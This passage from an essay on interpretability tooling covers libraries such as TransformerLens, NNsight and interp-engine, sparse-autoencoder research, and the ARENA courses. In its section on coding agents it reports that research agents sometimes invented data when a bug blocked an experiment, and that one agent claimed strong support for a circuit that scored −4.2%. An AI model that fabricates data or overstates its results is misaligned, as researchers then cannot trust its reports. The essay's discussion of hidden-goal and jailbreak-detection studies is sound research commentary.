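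None of this requires an interpretability library, because PyTorch, the framework in which developers write most open-weight models, has its own hooks. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example that activates three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which inverts the meaning of the model's answer from "truth" to "lie". The edit takes six lines with PyTorch's hooks and three with their own library, NNsight. This saving is small, but libraries save much more time when a researcher wants to patch hundreds of places, or to repeat an experiment on a second model without learning how its developers organised their code.

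These libraries' commands work best for a short, fixed sentence with a measurable answer in the next token. They help less with questions such as whether a model conceals its aims during a long task. No library command can decide which of thousands of tokens to examine or what to count as the answer, so a researcher would first have to make those choices.

### One common form for every model

Two models can perform nearly the same computation with very differently organised code. Nanda dealt with this in TransformerLens by writing a single transformer and loading each model's parameters into it. He explains in the library's *Getting Started* that a researcher can then run the same experiment on another model by changing the model name, but that this design makes the library's own code hard to read.

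A larger drawback emerged as developers released more kinds of model. For each new architecture, a design that many models share, somebody had to rewrite the model in the common form and check the result. At the release of version 2, the library covered roughly two dozen model families. According to Larson, support lagged behind the field, and requests for particular models kept accumulating. A design close to GPT-2's fitted the common form with modest changes, but Mamba, which reads text by updating a running summary and has no attention heads, did not fit.

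The work also had very little funding. In 2025 Bryce Meyer, then the library's maintainer, asked donors on the funding site Manifund for $10,000 for two months' work on a replacement for this system, and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. He estimated that $30,000 would let him manage the library for the rest of the year. Nanda paid for two months and said he had often heard complaints about the problem Meyer wanted to solve. Another commenter counted more than 500 public repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. The range of new models that a large part of the field could conveniently patch therefore depended partly on how much time one maintainer had.

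The rebuilt models also differed slightly from the originals. While loading a model, TransformerLens rewrote its parameters to simplify later analysis, for example by merging part of a rescaling step into the weights that follow it. Apart from rounding, this left the predicted probabilities unchanged, but it changed the activations, so a probe trained on the original model might fail on the rebuilt one. Version 3 keeps the original parameters, and older code that relies on the rewriting needs an extra command, as the TransformerLens migration guide explains.

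Rounding can matter more in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of several alternative MLPs, because a tiny error may change which MLPs are used. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test on one such model, Mixtral, in which the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is negligible compared with the gap of 2.74 between the logits for "Mary" and "John", but someone measuring a very small effect would need to check for these errors.

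### Leaving the original model in place

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took the opposite approach with NNsight, which leaves each model's own code alone and inserts the researcher's operations while that code runs. NNsight works with any PyTorch network, so researchers can study a new model without rebuilding it first. The nnsight package page, last updated in November 2026, also lists wrappers for image generators and for vLLM, a program that runs language models at high speed.

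NNsight keeps the experiment separate from the model. The researcher describes the edit in a block of code, which the library can run locally or, with `remote=True`, send to NDIF, the shared computing service, where large models are already in memory. Several people can run different experiments on the same copy of a model without interfering with one another. Trusted colleagues at Anthropic could also share a Garcon server, but Garcon ran any code they sent it, which would be unsafe for a service open to strangers. NDIF can also finish the calculation on its own machines, so in a patching experiment it can send back the logit gap without sending the activations.

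The team compared the libraries' speed by running activation patching on 32 IOI sentences. On a machine with four high-end graphics processors, TransformerLens took 20.6 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B and NNsight took 6.0. Once the model was loaded, both libraries, along with pyvene and baukit, patched the sentences in about a third of a second. The team concluded that researchers with their own hardware should choose a library mainly for its features and ease of use.

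Running a model remotely on NDIF avoids the loading time but adds a roughly constant communication delay. In its developers' tests, NDIF was faster than a local machine for models with at least 3 billion parameters. It therefore makes large models much easier to study but offers no speed advantage on GPT-2 small. Researchers can use only the models that NDIF hosts, which do not include closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

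Researchers who leave a model's original code in place have to work with its inconsistencies. Dumas (2025) points out in *nnterp* that GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h`, while Llama's are at `model.model.layers`. The original code can also change. Most researchers load open-weight models through Hugging Face's Transformers library. In version 4.54, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return an array of activations instead of a list with that array as its first item. Code that took the first item still ran, but it now got the activations for the first sentence in the batch. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

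The nnterp library adds one set of names on top of NNsight, so a researcher can write `layers_output[5]` for GPT-2, Llama or Gemma while still running the original model. When nnterp loads a model, it checks that the activations have the expected shapes and that an intervention changes the output. These checks caught the problem with version 4.54 on the day of its release.

Dumas included ready-made commands in nnterp for steering and for the logit lens, which converts the vectors in a middle layer into a prediction of what the model would answer at that point. In the version he described in 2025, researchers could read and change the output of a whole layer, attention block or MLP, but the common names did not yet extend to individual MLP neurons or to the queries, keys and values inside the attention heads. Attention probabilities, which measure how much a head draws on each earlier token,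 were available for only some models. nnterp was therefore well suited to comparing whole layers across many models. For the models it supported, TransformerLens offered more for studying circuits made of individual heads, such as the one for IOI.

### The libraries in 2026

TransformerLens has since adopted much of the NNsight approach. Version 3, released in April 2026, runs Hugging Face's original code through an adapter that translates its names into the ones TransformerLens users already know. Contributors now write one adapter per architecture instead of rebuilding the models. The library supported 48 architectures at the release and has since passed 50, including Mamba and LLaVA, a model that accepts images. It covers more than 9,000 models, most of which share an architecture with many others.

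Newcomers still start with GPT-2. The front page of TransformerLens describes a library for "GPT-2 Style language models", and its opening example loads GPT-2 small. NNsight's opening example also uses GPT-2. A small model suits a first example because it runs on any laptop. Nanda's 2025 guide, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, likewise suggests practising on GPT-2 small but recommends Qwen3 as the default family. The opening examples therefore needn't determine what people study later, though they do give newcomers working code for GPT-2.

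The test suite probably has more influence on what researchers can rely on. TransformerLens's main benchmark for checking that a model works assumes the model has the parts of a transformer, so it cannot check Mamba. The developers wrote 81 separate tests for the two Mamba versions. They plan to revisit the benchmark if models that combine transformer and Mamba designs become a priority or if a user asks. This is a reasonable way to ration volunteer effort, but researchers are less likely to ask for better support for a design few of them have tried.

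Large models are also still awkward to work with. A model with 70 billion parameters is too big for one 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Version 2 had an option to spread a model over several processors, but according to the migration guide for version 3, the developers are still working out how to replace it. The library supports many more architectures than it did, but a researcher who wants to study a very large model may still do better with NDIF.

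The newest of these libraries was designed for large models from the start. On 31 August 2026 Johnny Lin released interp-engine, the software behind the website Neuronpedia. He built it on vLLM, which normally gives access only to the vectors that pass between layers. With interp-engine, researchers can read and change activations at 34 standard points in models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that, on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it processes more than 40 times as much text in a given time as Hugging Face's library. In his demonstration of a single analysis, it finished about seven times as fast. This should help most with experiments in which a large model writes long answers or handles many prompts at once. These used to be among the experiments that needed the most computing time, but it's too early to tell whether researchers will now run more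 of them.

### What researchers gained

Shared libraries have made studies easier to repeat. TransformerLens has a notebook that replicates the IOI study, and its gallery includes an outsider's partial replication of Anthropic's work on induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. A researcher can also test a published result on a second model with much less work than in 2021.

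But shared code does not always run. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility. Common causes, in human work too, were trouble loading the model, arrays of the wrong shape and missing packages. The standard was strict, because the team counted a failure if any of an AI evaluator's three runs found one. Still, a stable library ought to prevent many of these problems.

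Libraries also help researchers get quick feedback. In his 2025 guide, Nanda suggests that people exploring a model aim for a new plot every few minutes and try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. This is good advice for beginners, who learn most from frequent results, but it also steers them away from experiments that take an hour to run. Which experiments take that long depends partly on the library they use.

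Most of all, libraries let people do interpretability research who would otherwise have needed a job at an AI company. Callum McDougall commented on Manifund that TransformerLens had been invaluable in creating ARENA. The 500 repositories on Manifund's page suggest wide use, although some are probably course exercises. Companies have also become more willing to share tools. Anthropic kept Garcon to itself but later released a library for finding circuits that two of its fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, had developed.

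### What AI coding agents change

Researchers use libraries partly because writing their own code takes time, but AI coding agents can now write it for them. *You and Your Research Agent*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes experiments that an agent called Scribe ran on a genomics model, a vision transformer and an image generator, none of which TransformerLens was designed for. In one test, the researchers gave Scribe the genome of *E. coli*, an SAE and some example code, and asked it to find interesting features. It found one that responds to ribosomal RNA, a feature human researchers had already reported. For the image generator, Scribe computed a steering vector from smiling and frowning faces and applied it to new pictures.

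Agents also cope fairly well with the inconsistencies that libraries hide. Bai and colleagues observed that when an agent's code failed because of a missing name or a wrong shape, the agent often listed the available names or inspected the arrays and then corrected the code. Human researchers can use nnterp to avoid this work. If agents can do it with little effort, a common set of names matters less, and so does choosing a model that a library already supports.

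But agents also make libraries easier to extend. Larson is developing a tool that would have Claude draft the adapter for a new architecture, and hopes to automate the job eventually. Lin built interp-engine from scratch with AI assistance. If maintainers can add new models within days, researchers have less reason to write their own code.

Language models tend to pick popular software when the choice is left to them. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. NumPy, a very common numerical library, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. Each model used between 32 and 39 libraries across all the tasks. The instructions told the models to use an external library, but the preferences were similar when the team varied that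 instruction. These models are now old, and the tasks did not involve interpretability. Gu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026, according to *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026). If the tendency carries over to interpretability, agents will favour TransformerLens, because the web has so much example code for it.

People can also tell an agent which tools to use through instruction files, which they share on the website skills.sh and the agent reads before starting a task. One such file, *transformer-lens-interpretability*, describes TransformerLens as the "de facto standard library" for research on GPT-style models, and its suggested uses include analysing the IOI circuit. The file recommends NNsight or pyvene only for non-transformer models. An agent that follows it would probably begin a study of a large Llama model with TransformerLens, even if NDIF would suit the project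 better.

Like TransformerLens, NNsight has such a file. *nnsight-remote-interpretability* (2026), on skills.sh, promotes NNsight on the grounds that the same code runs on GPT-2 locally or on Llama 3.1 405B remotely. The site had recorded 282 installations of it. NNsight's developers also publish instructions for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Lin suggests that users ask for interp-engine in their prompts. Such instructions can counteract a preference for popular software as easily as they can reinforce it. Giving a language model the relevant library's source code, as Nanda advises, should also help less familiar libraries.

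In one open-ended project that Bai and colleagues examined, an interpretability agent looking for circuits related to uncertainty had written its code to switch to GPT-2 Medium if the intended model failed to load, and the project became a study of GPT-2. In another, an agent replicating the IOI study concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its proposed circuit had a performance score of −4.2%. The researchers suspect that it remembered the published conclusion. These are only two cases, but they suggest that agents may fall back on familiar models and findings when an experiment goes wrong. People who build agents may encourage this, because published circuits are convenient tests. For example, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) used six earlier circuit analyses to compare an agent's explanations with those of human experts.

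Nobody seems to have counted which libraries and models agents choose for interpretability work. A researcher could test this with little effort by giving the same agent a set of questions that do not mention a model, once with no instruction file, once with the file for TransformerLens and once with the file for NNsight. If the agent switched libraries but kept studying GPT-2, that would suggest its training affects its choice of model more than the instructions do. On present evidence, agents probably let determined researchers study a wider range of models, but people who accept an agent's first suggestion may end up using much the same tools as before.

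Custom code also needs checking, so established libraries keep an advantage even when new code is easy to write. Goodfire's researchers found that their agents sometimes invented data when a bug blocked an experiment, or mistook an error for a breakthrough, and that human checking had become the main bottleneck. With a shared library, many users share some of that work. When Lin compared interp-engine with other software on more than 50 models, he found several errors in the other software and helped to correct them, which benefited everyone who used it. An error in code written for a single project may never be found. Automated checking could reduce this advantage. The human experts in Bai and colleagues' study needed 2.2 hours on average to assess a piece of research, whereas the AI evaluator usually took less than half an hour for agents' work and about an hour for code written by people.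 It caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts had found and another 51 they had missed.

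## Ready-made model parts and the rise and retreat of sparse autoencoders

With TransformerLens, a researcher can move an experiment from one model to another by changing the model's name. But an SAE works on only one model, and usually only one layer of it, so anyone who wants to use another group's SAEs has to study the model that group chose. SAEs are the best-documented case of how ready-made parts affect a field, because several teams wrote down why they picked their models and others later tested whether the SAEs had been worth the effort.

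### What an SAE computes

An SAE takes a vector of activations, *x*, and converts it into a much longer vector, *z*, in which most entries are zero. Researchers call these entries features. The SAE then tries to rebuild *x* from the few features that are active:

*z* = *f*(*Ex* + *a*)

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Training sets the numbers in *E*, *D*, *a* and *b*. The function *f* sets most features to zero. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero whenever its value falls below that feature's own threshold. Each column of *D* is a direction in the model's activations, so the reconstruction *x̂* is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. According to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), *z* is often at least 32 times as long as *x* in *circuit-tracer*. At 32 times, GPT-2 small's 768 numbers would become 24,576 features.

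Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimises as

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the number of active features multiplied by λ, the penalty for each one. If λ is 0.1, an SAE with 50 active features and an error of 4 has a loss of 9. One with 20 active features and an error of 6 has a loss of 8, so training favours it. Neither term measures whether people can understand the features. Researchers check that afterwards by reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly, or by asking a language model to describe what those texts have in common.

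### Why a trained part ties research to one model

Each direction in *D* is a list of coordinates, and every model has its own coordinate system. An SAE for GPT-2 small takes 768 numbers as input, but a layer of Gemma 2 9B produces 3,584. Even when the lengths match, two models store information along different directions. Researchers therefore have to train new SAEs for each new model.

Training SAEs takes a lot of computing power and storage. An SAE with 131,072 features for one layer of Gemma 2 9B has about 940 million parameters, a tenth as many as the model, and one with a million features has about 7.5 billion. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 SAEs for the main Gemma Scope release, on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk and used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Anyone can download the SAEs for free,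 so an academic who needs them can start on Gemma 2 the same day instead of spending months preparing a different model.

For *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B and 9B because they preferred models that already had SAEs, to reduce training costs. Gemma Scope also includes SAEs for the 27B model, but nobody had published a list of what those SAEs' features stood for, so the 9B model was the largest they could use.

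Descriptions also affected which SAEs people chose for a given model. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that *AxBench* used relatively dense SAEs, with many features active at once, because those were the ones with descriptions on Neuronpedia. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE chosen for the same reason in part of its study. This is more direct evidence than the counts of papers, because the researchers themselves say they chose what to study based on which part was available. We don't know which model they would have chosen otherwise, and it might have been another of about the same size.

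Ready-made parts also include checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Researchers need them to study how a circuit forms, but most developers publish only the finished model. In 2023 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia, a set of 16 models with 154 checkpoints each. Eleven of each model's checkpoints come from the first 512 of 143,000 training steps, so researchers can look closely at the earliest changes. The models are weak by current standards, but getting the same checkpoints for a new model means training it from scratch. The research institute Ai2 also publishes checkpoints for its OLMo models.

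| Release | Models it covers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) | Its own 16 models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 154 checkpoints per model |
| Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and some layers of 27B | More than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features |
| Llama Scope (Fudan University, 2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 SAEs with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each |
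| Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | SAEs and related parts with over a trillion parameters in total |

Two other resources make the SAEs easier to use. SAELens, a library that Joseph Bloom and others developed, trains SAEs and loads published ones. Neuronpedia gives each feature its own web page, with the texts that activate it, the tokens it makes more likely and usually a description written by a language model. In late November 2026, Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of data and let visitors search 50 million features and other directions. These figures are weak evidence of how many people use the site.

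The site's home page listed 43 models at that time, including 21 versions of Gemma, 12 of Qwen and 3 of Llama. Qwen, however, is used far more than Gemma in AI papers from 2026. The list counts the base and chat versions of a model separately, which inflates Gemma's share somewhat. Still, a researcher who starts by looking for available parts will come across Gemma far more often than one who starts with the models other people use. Some of the parts come from outside Google DeepMind. David Chanin, an independent contributor to the site, has published SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and Alibaba has released a set called Qwen Scope for its own models.

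### How reconstruction became the goal

Two results in the autumn of 2023 started the work on SAEs. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on small Pythia models and found that the features were easier to interpret than individual neurons. They also used the features to examine the IOI task. Anthropic's researchers split the 512 MLP neurons of a tiny one-layer model into more than 4,000 features. In May 2024 Anthropic reported millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main products. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question.

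Many researchers then tried to design better SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues list eight designs from 2023 and 2024, six of which appeared between 26 April and 31 July 2024. The original design penalised the total strength of the features, which made the SAE underestimate their strength. The gated SAE separated the decision to use a feature from the estimate of its strength. TopK kept a fixed number of features for each input, while BatchTopK fixed the total across a batch, so that complicated inputs could use more. JumpReLU appeared in the same few months.

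Researchers usually judged a new SAE design by its reconstruction error at a given number of active features. They could calculate both without labels or human judgement and compare the results with earlier papers. The score was therefore also a kind of shared tool, and it made a paper on SAE design much easier to finish than one showing that SAEs helped with a practical problem.

Gemma Scope came out at the end of July 2024, too late to have caused this wave. The wave is better explained by Anthropic's striking results, a convenient score, and SAEs for small models, such as the set for GPT-2 small that Bloom published early that year. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was already committed to SAEs in the spring of 2024, when its two main goals were to scale them to larger models and to do more basic research on them.

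### What happened when researchers tested SAEs on other tasks

SAEs did badly in some early tests. Kantamneni and colleagues mention two from 2024. In one, SAE features were worse than ordinary neurons at separating geographical facts, and in the other they were worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge of bioweapons from a model. There were also a few successes, each on a single example. Three larger studies came out within about three months in early 2025.

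*AxBench* came first, in January. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features and had a language model write passages with and without each concept. Each method had to detect which passages contained the concept. They scored detection by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, each method had to make Gemma include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

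| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added parameters | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

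The last two rows use the same SAEs. When the team chose features with labelled examples instead of trusting the descriptions, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. Much of the failure at detection therefore came from the descriptions. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. Steering did not improve. The methods that beat SAEs at detection needed 144 examples per concept, which cost less than a cent at the prices the team paid.

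*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* followed in February. It tested probes on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising a front-page headline or judging whether one sentence follows from another. An ordinary probe uses all the numbers in an activation vector, while the SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this to help in difficult conditions, because a probe limited to meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns. They tested this with small training sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data.

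The team tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had other methods. For each dataset, they chose the best of five standard methods on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data, then repeated this with SAE probes added to the options. In ordinary conditions, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful advantage when training sets were small or classes were unbalanced. For the other two conditions, the team compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear probe, and the SAE probes usually did worse.

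One feature shows how this could happen. It detected the phrase "living room" in English text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the team translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC dropped to 0.64, because the feature responded to the English words but not their French equivalent.

The results also depended on which methods the SAE probes were compared with. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. When the team let SAE probes combine information from every token, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of a sample of 60 datasets. Their share of wins fell to 8.7% after the team gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they had "really wanted SAEs to win", but promising results disappeared whenever they found a stronger method to compare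 with.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their own negative results. They tried to detect when a user wanted help with something harmful, even if the request contained a jailbreak, a trick to get around a model's refusals. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others with different jailbreaks. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for example by asking the model only to repeat a dangerous-looking text in capital letters.

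Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe on a single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction *x̂* instead of the original activations, and it did worse on the new prompts too. This suggests the SAEs lost some of the relevant information.

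The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs were not useless but were unlikely to be a "game-changer", and they suspected the field had over-invested in them. They based this on all three studies and on other known faults of SAEs, and said their own experiment alone would not have been enough.

These three studies overlap in authors and tools. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan helped write both of the probing studies, and all three relied mainly on Gemma Scope, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments with Llama Scope. A flaw in Gemma Scope could therefore have affected all three. But Rajamanoharan had led the papers on gated and JumpReLU SAEs, and Nanda had worked on both, so neither had an obvious reason to look for evidence against SAEs.

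### What the reconstruction score had missed

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared all eight designs on their probing tasks. Newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. According to Kantamneni and Engels, newer designs also do not consistently do better on most of the practical tasks in SAEBench, a set of tests that Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and others built for comparing SAEs. Over more than a year, SAEs had improved at reconstruction but had improved little on anything else the researchers could measure.

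*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests a reason. The researchers used artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can evidently reconstruct its input fairly well from the wrong features. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in important ways, but researchers can't run this check on a real model because they don't know its true features.

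Google DeepMind's team later came to a similar view of its own work, as part of a wider change of strategy. It concluded that it had made serious tactical mistakes in 2024 by measuring reconstruction and sparsity instead of performance on tasks. In six months of work after Anthropic's 2023 paper, the team had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations understandable in general. A perfect reconstruction would have been easy to interpret, but the team did not know how to interpret an error that was smaller but still not zero. It thought it had learned far more from tests like the one on harmful requests.

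The reconstruction score shows how a tool can change what a field works on without anyone intending it. Everyone could see the score improve, so the work looked productive. A team that tried to detect harmful requests in early 2024 would have had no standard score to report, and its first results would probably have been disappointing, but it might have saved other researchers a year.

### The case for SAEs as a way to discover things

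Sam Marks, whose team had run an experiment in finding a model's hidden goal, objected to the conclusions people drew from probing. He argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce better probes, because a researcher with thousands of labelled examples already knows what to look for and can train a probe to find it. Another commenter added that a model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the dataset's, so an SAE that correctly identified the model's concept would still do worse on the test.

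A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is something people need to detect, so a large gap still counts against SAEs. Both positions seem reasonable, because they concern different uses. The tests are good evidence against using SAEs as detectors when labelled examples are available, but they are much weaker evidence about whether SAEs can help researchers find things they did not know to look for.

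SAEs have had some successes of that kind. DeepMind's team credits them with helping to reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and to uncover a hidden goal. Smith and colleagues used them to find that one of their datasets contained accidental clues, such as prompts that ended in brackets. In the study of 113 datasets, one SAE feature seemed to conflict with the labels in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The team had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the result differed from the label for a quarter of them. Logistic regression could find such errors too, but the single SAE feature was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

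Marks also described a use for SAEs when suitable data are missing. He and his colleagues had studied a classifier that guessed people's occupations from short biographies and relied partly on their gender. They switched off the SAE features related to gender, without examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Marks still thinks switching off SAE features could help where there is no such shortcut. In the hidden-goal experiment, searching the training data by meaning was also a good alternative to SAEs.

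Jørgensen and Hansen defend SAEs for steering as well. They suspected that bad feature descriptions had caused much of the failure in *AxBench*, so they matched Gemma Scope features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, SAEs steered about as well on several topics as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still less well than prompting. But the method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find no good feature for it.

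Two surveys from late 2026 treat SAEs as one method among many. Barez and colleagues compare them with older techniques such as principal component analysis, and list faults that include duplicate features and features that change when researchers retrain with a different random start. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). They conclude that an SAE can be useful for controlling a model even if researchers have misunderstood what its features do, and that a reusable set of features can still help with exploration. For known targets, they recommend comparing SAEs with direct methods. They cite a study of controlling which language a model answers in, where the difference between average activations scored 84.5 and an SAE version scored 42.3. The two used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

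### What the tools added

Researchers worked on SAEs partly because, if SAEs had worked as hoped, they would have made nearly every other interpretability problem easier. That was a good reason to try them even without convenient tools, so the amount of work on SAEs is not by itself evidence that tools steered the field.

Kantamneni and Engels studied the same datasets with SAEs and with simpler methods. They eventually found the same problems both ways, but write that it was considerably easier with existing resources such as Neuronpedia. That advantage came from the website as well as from the method. In principle, somebody could build the same kind of page for any direction in a model, and Neuronpedia has started to do so. In November 2026 it announced pages for 8.6 million ordinary neurons in nine models. If researchers use these as much as the SAE pages, that would suggest the website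 was a large part of the attraction of SAEs.

In a 2025 paper, Hanna and colleagues wrote that work using trained parts such as SAEs "abounds", while work that joins the features into circuits was "scarce". They blamed the software. Researchers had several libraries for training the parts, including SAELens, but only one for finding circuits made of features, and no library covered the whole process.

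Their own library, circuit-tracer, was meant to fill this gap. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activations. Given a prompt, the library finds the active features and calculates how strongly each one directly affects the others and the answer. It then removes the weakest connections and draws the rest as a graph. In one demonstration, Gemma 2 2B had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph included features for Texas. When the team suppressed these and strengthened features for California, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

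The explanation for the lack of circuit work is plausible, but Hanna and colleagues did not count the papers, and circuit work is also hard for other reasons. It needs a trained part for every layer, and people still have to label and group most of the features by hand. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it often doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Circuit studies might have remained less common than studies of single features even with excellent software. Counting circuit studies before and after the release, on models with and without transcoders, would help settle this.

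circuit-tracer has the same dependence on particular models as SAEs. When Hanna and colleagues published their paper in November 2025, transcoders were available for Gemma 2 2B, a small Llama and the Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters. Only Gemma 2 2B would run on a free Colab account. A student without a good graphics card could therefore trace a circuit for the first time, as long as it was a circuit in that model or in one of the two that Neuronpedia offered through its website.

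### Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens

In 2026 Anthropic released two methods for reading activations, and Neuronpedia hosts both. Natural language autoencoders translate activations into text, so a researcher can read a description without looking up a list of features. The Jacobian lens is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Barez and colleagues group this lens with the logit lens as a way to interpret what a model computes in its middle layers.

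The early history of natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens resembles that of SAEs. Neuronpedia announced natural language autoencoders on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, on 17 May 2026 and invited contributions. These began arriving in June, and by 10 July the site had added one with 1.5 billion parameters. The July post also introduced the Jacobian lens, and on 15 October Neuronpedia announced an improved version, the J++ lens. The first SAE redesign listed by Kantamneni and colleagues came more than six months after the original SAE, so the Jacobian lens got its first improvement about twice as fast. Shared infrastructure probably helped, but AI assistance has also made research faster in general.

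*AxBench* appeared about fifteen months after Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs. At that pace, comparable tests of natural language autoencoders would arrive in August 2027. They could come much sooner, because researchers now have benchmarks and a list of simple methods to compare against, and because the SAE results made many of them more cautious. However, a fluent text description of an activation is easy to believe even if it is wrong, much as a good reconstruction was easy to mistake for understanding.

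Researchers could run a simple early test by training several models to have different hidden goals. One group of investigators would get the new method, while other groups would get SAEs, linear probes or only the ability to talk to the models. If the first group did not find the goals more often or more quickly than the others, there would be little reason to spend a year improving the method's descriptions.

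## Courses, reading lists and mentoring programmes

A library saves work only for people who know how to run the experiments it supports. Newcomers have to learn how, and the examples they learn from are an easy starting point for a first project. In the worked example with ten researchers, a course would raise *p*, the chance of solving a question, when the question draws on what the exercises teach.

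ARENA's bootcamp is small, with 82 participants across its three runs between September 2025 and June 2026. But the exercises are free online, and in August 2026 Kaieda counted 777 copies of the code repository made by other users (*I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, 2026). Other programmes also teach from the material. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time course in Sydney and Melbourne that used ARENA's curriculum, which 19 of 21 participants finished.

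### What ARENA's exercises cover

Interpretability is the largest chapter of the course. By August 2026 it had twelve sets of exercises in five parts.

| Part | Exercise sets | What students work on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Transformers from Scratch | Building a model like GPT-2 |
| 1.2 | Intro to Mech Interp | TransformerLens and induction heads |
| 1.3 | Linear Probes; Function Vectors & Model Steering; Interpretability with SAEs; Activation Oracles | Reading and changing activations, in models that include GPT-2 and Gemma |
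| 1.4 | Indirect Object Identification; SAE Circuits | The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small; graphs of connected features |
| 1.5 | Balanced Bracket Classifier; Grokking & Modular Arithmetic; OthelloGPT; Superposition & SAEs | Small models trained on artificial tasks |

Function vectors are directions that make a model carry out a simple task, such as giving a word's opposite. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

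McDougall treats the first set as a prerequisite for the newer ones and the second as useful groundwork for some of them. Students can then take the remaining sets in any order. The newer sets take a day or two each, but the bootcamp gives the whole chapter one week, and some participants in 2026 reported getting through only about half of the material planned for that week. ARENA graduates may therefore have studied little in common beyond a model like GPT-2 and its induction heads. BlueDot Impact's *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a course unit built on the same exercises, also treats these two topics as core and IOI as optional.

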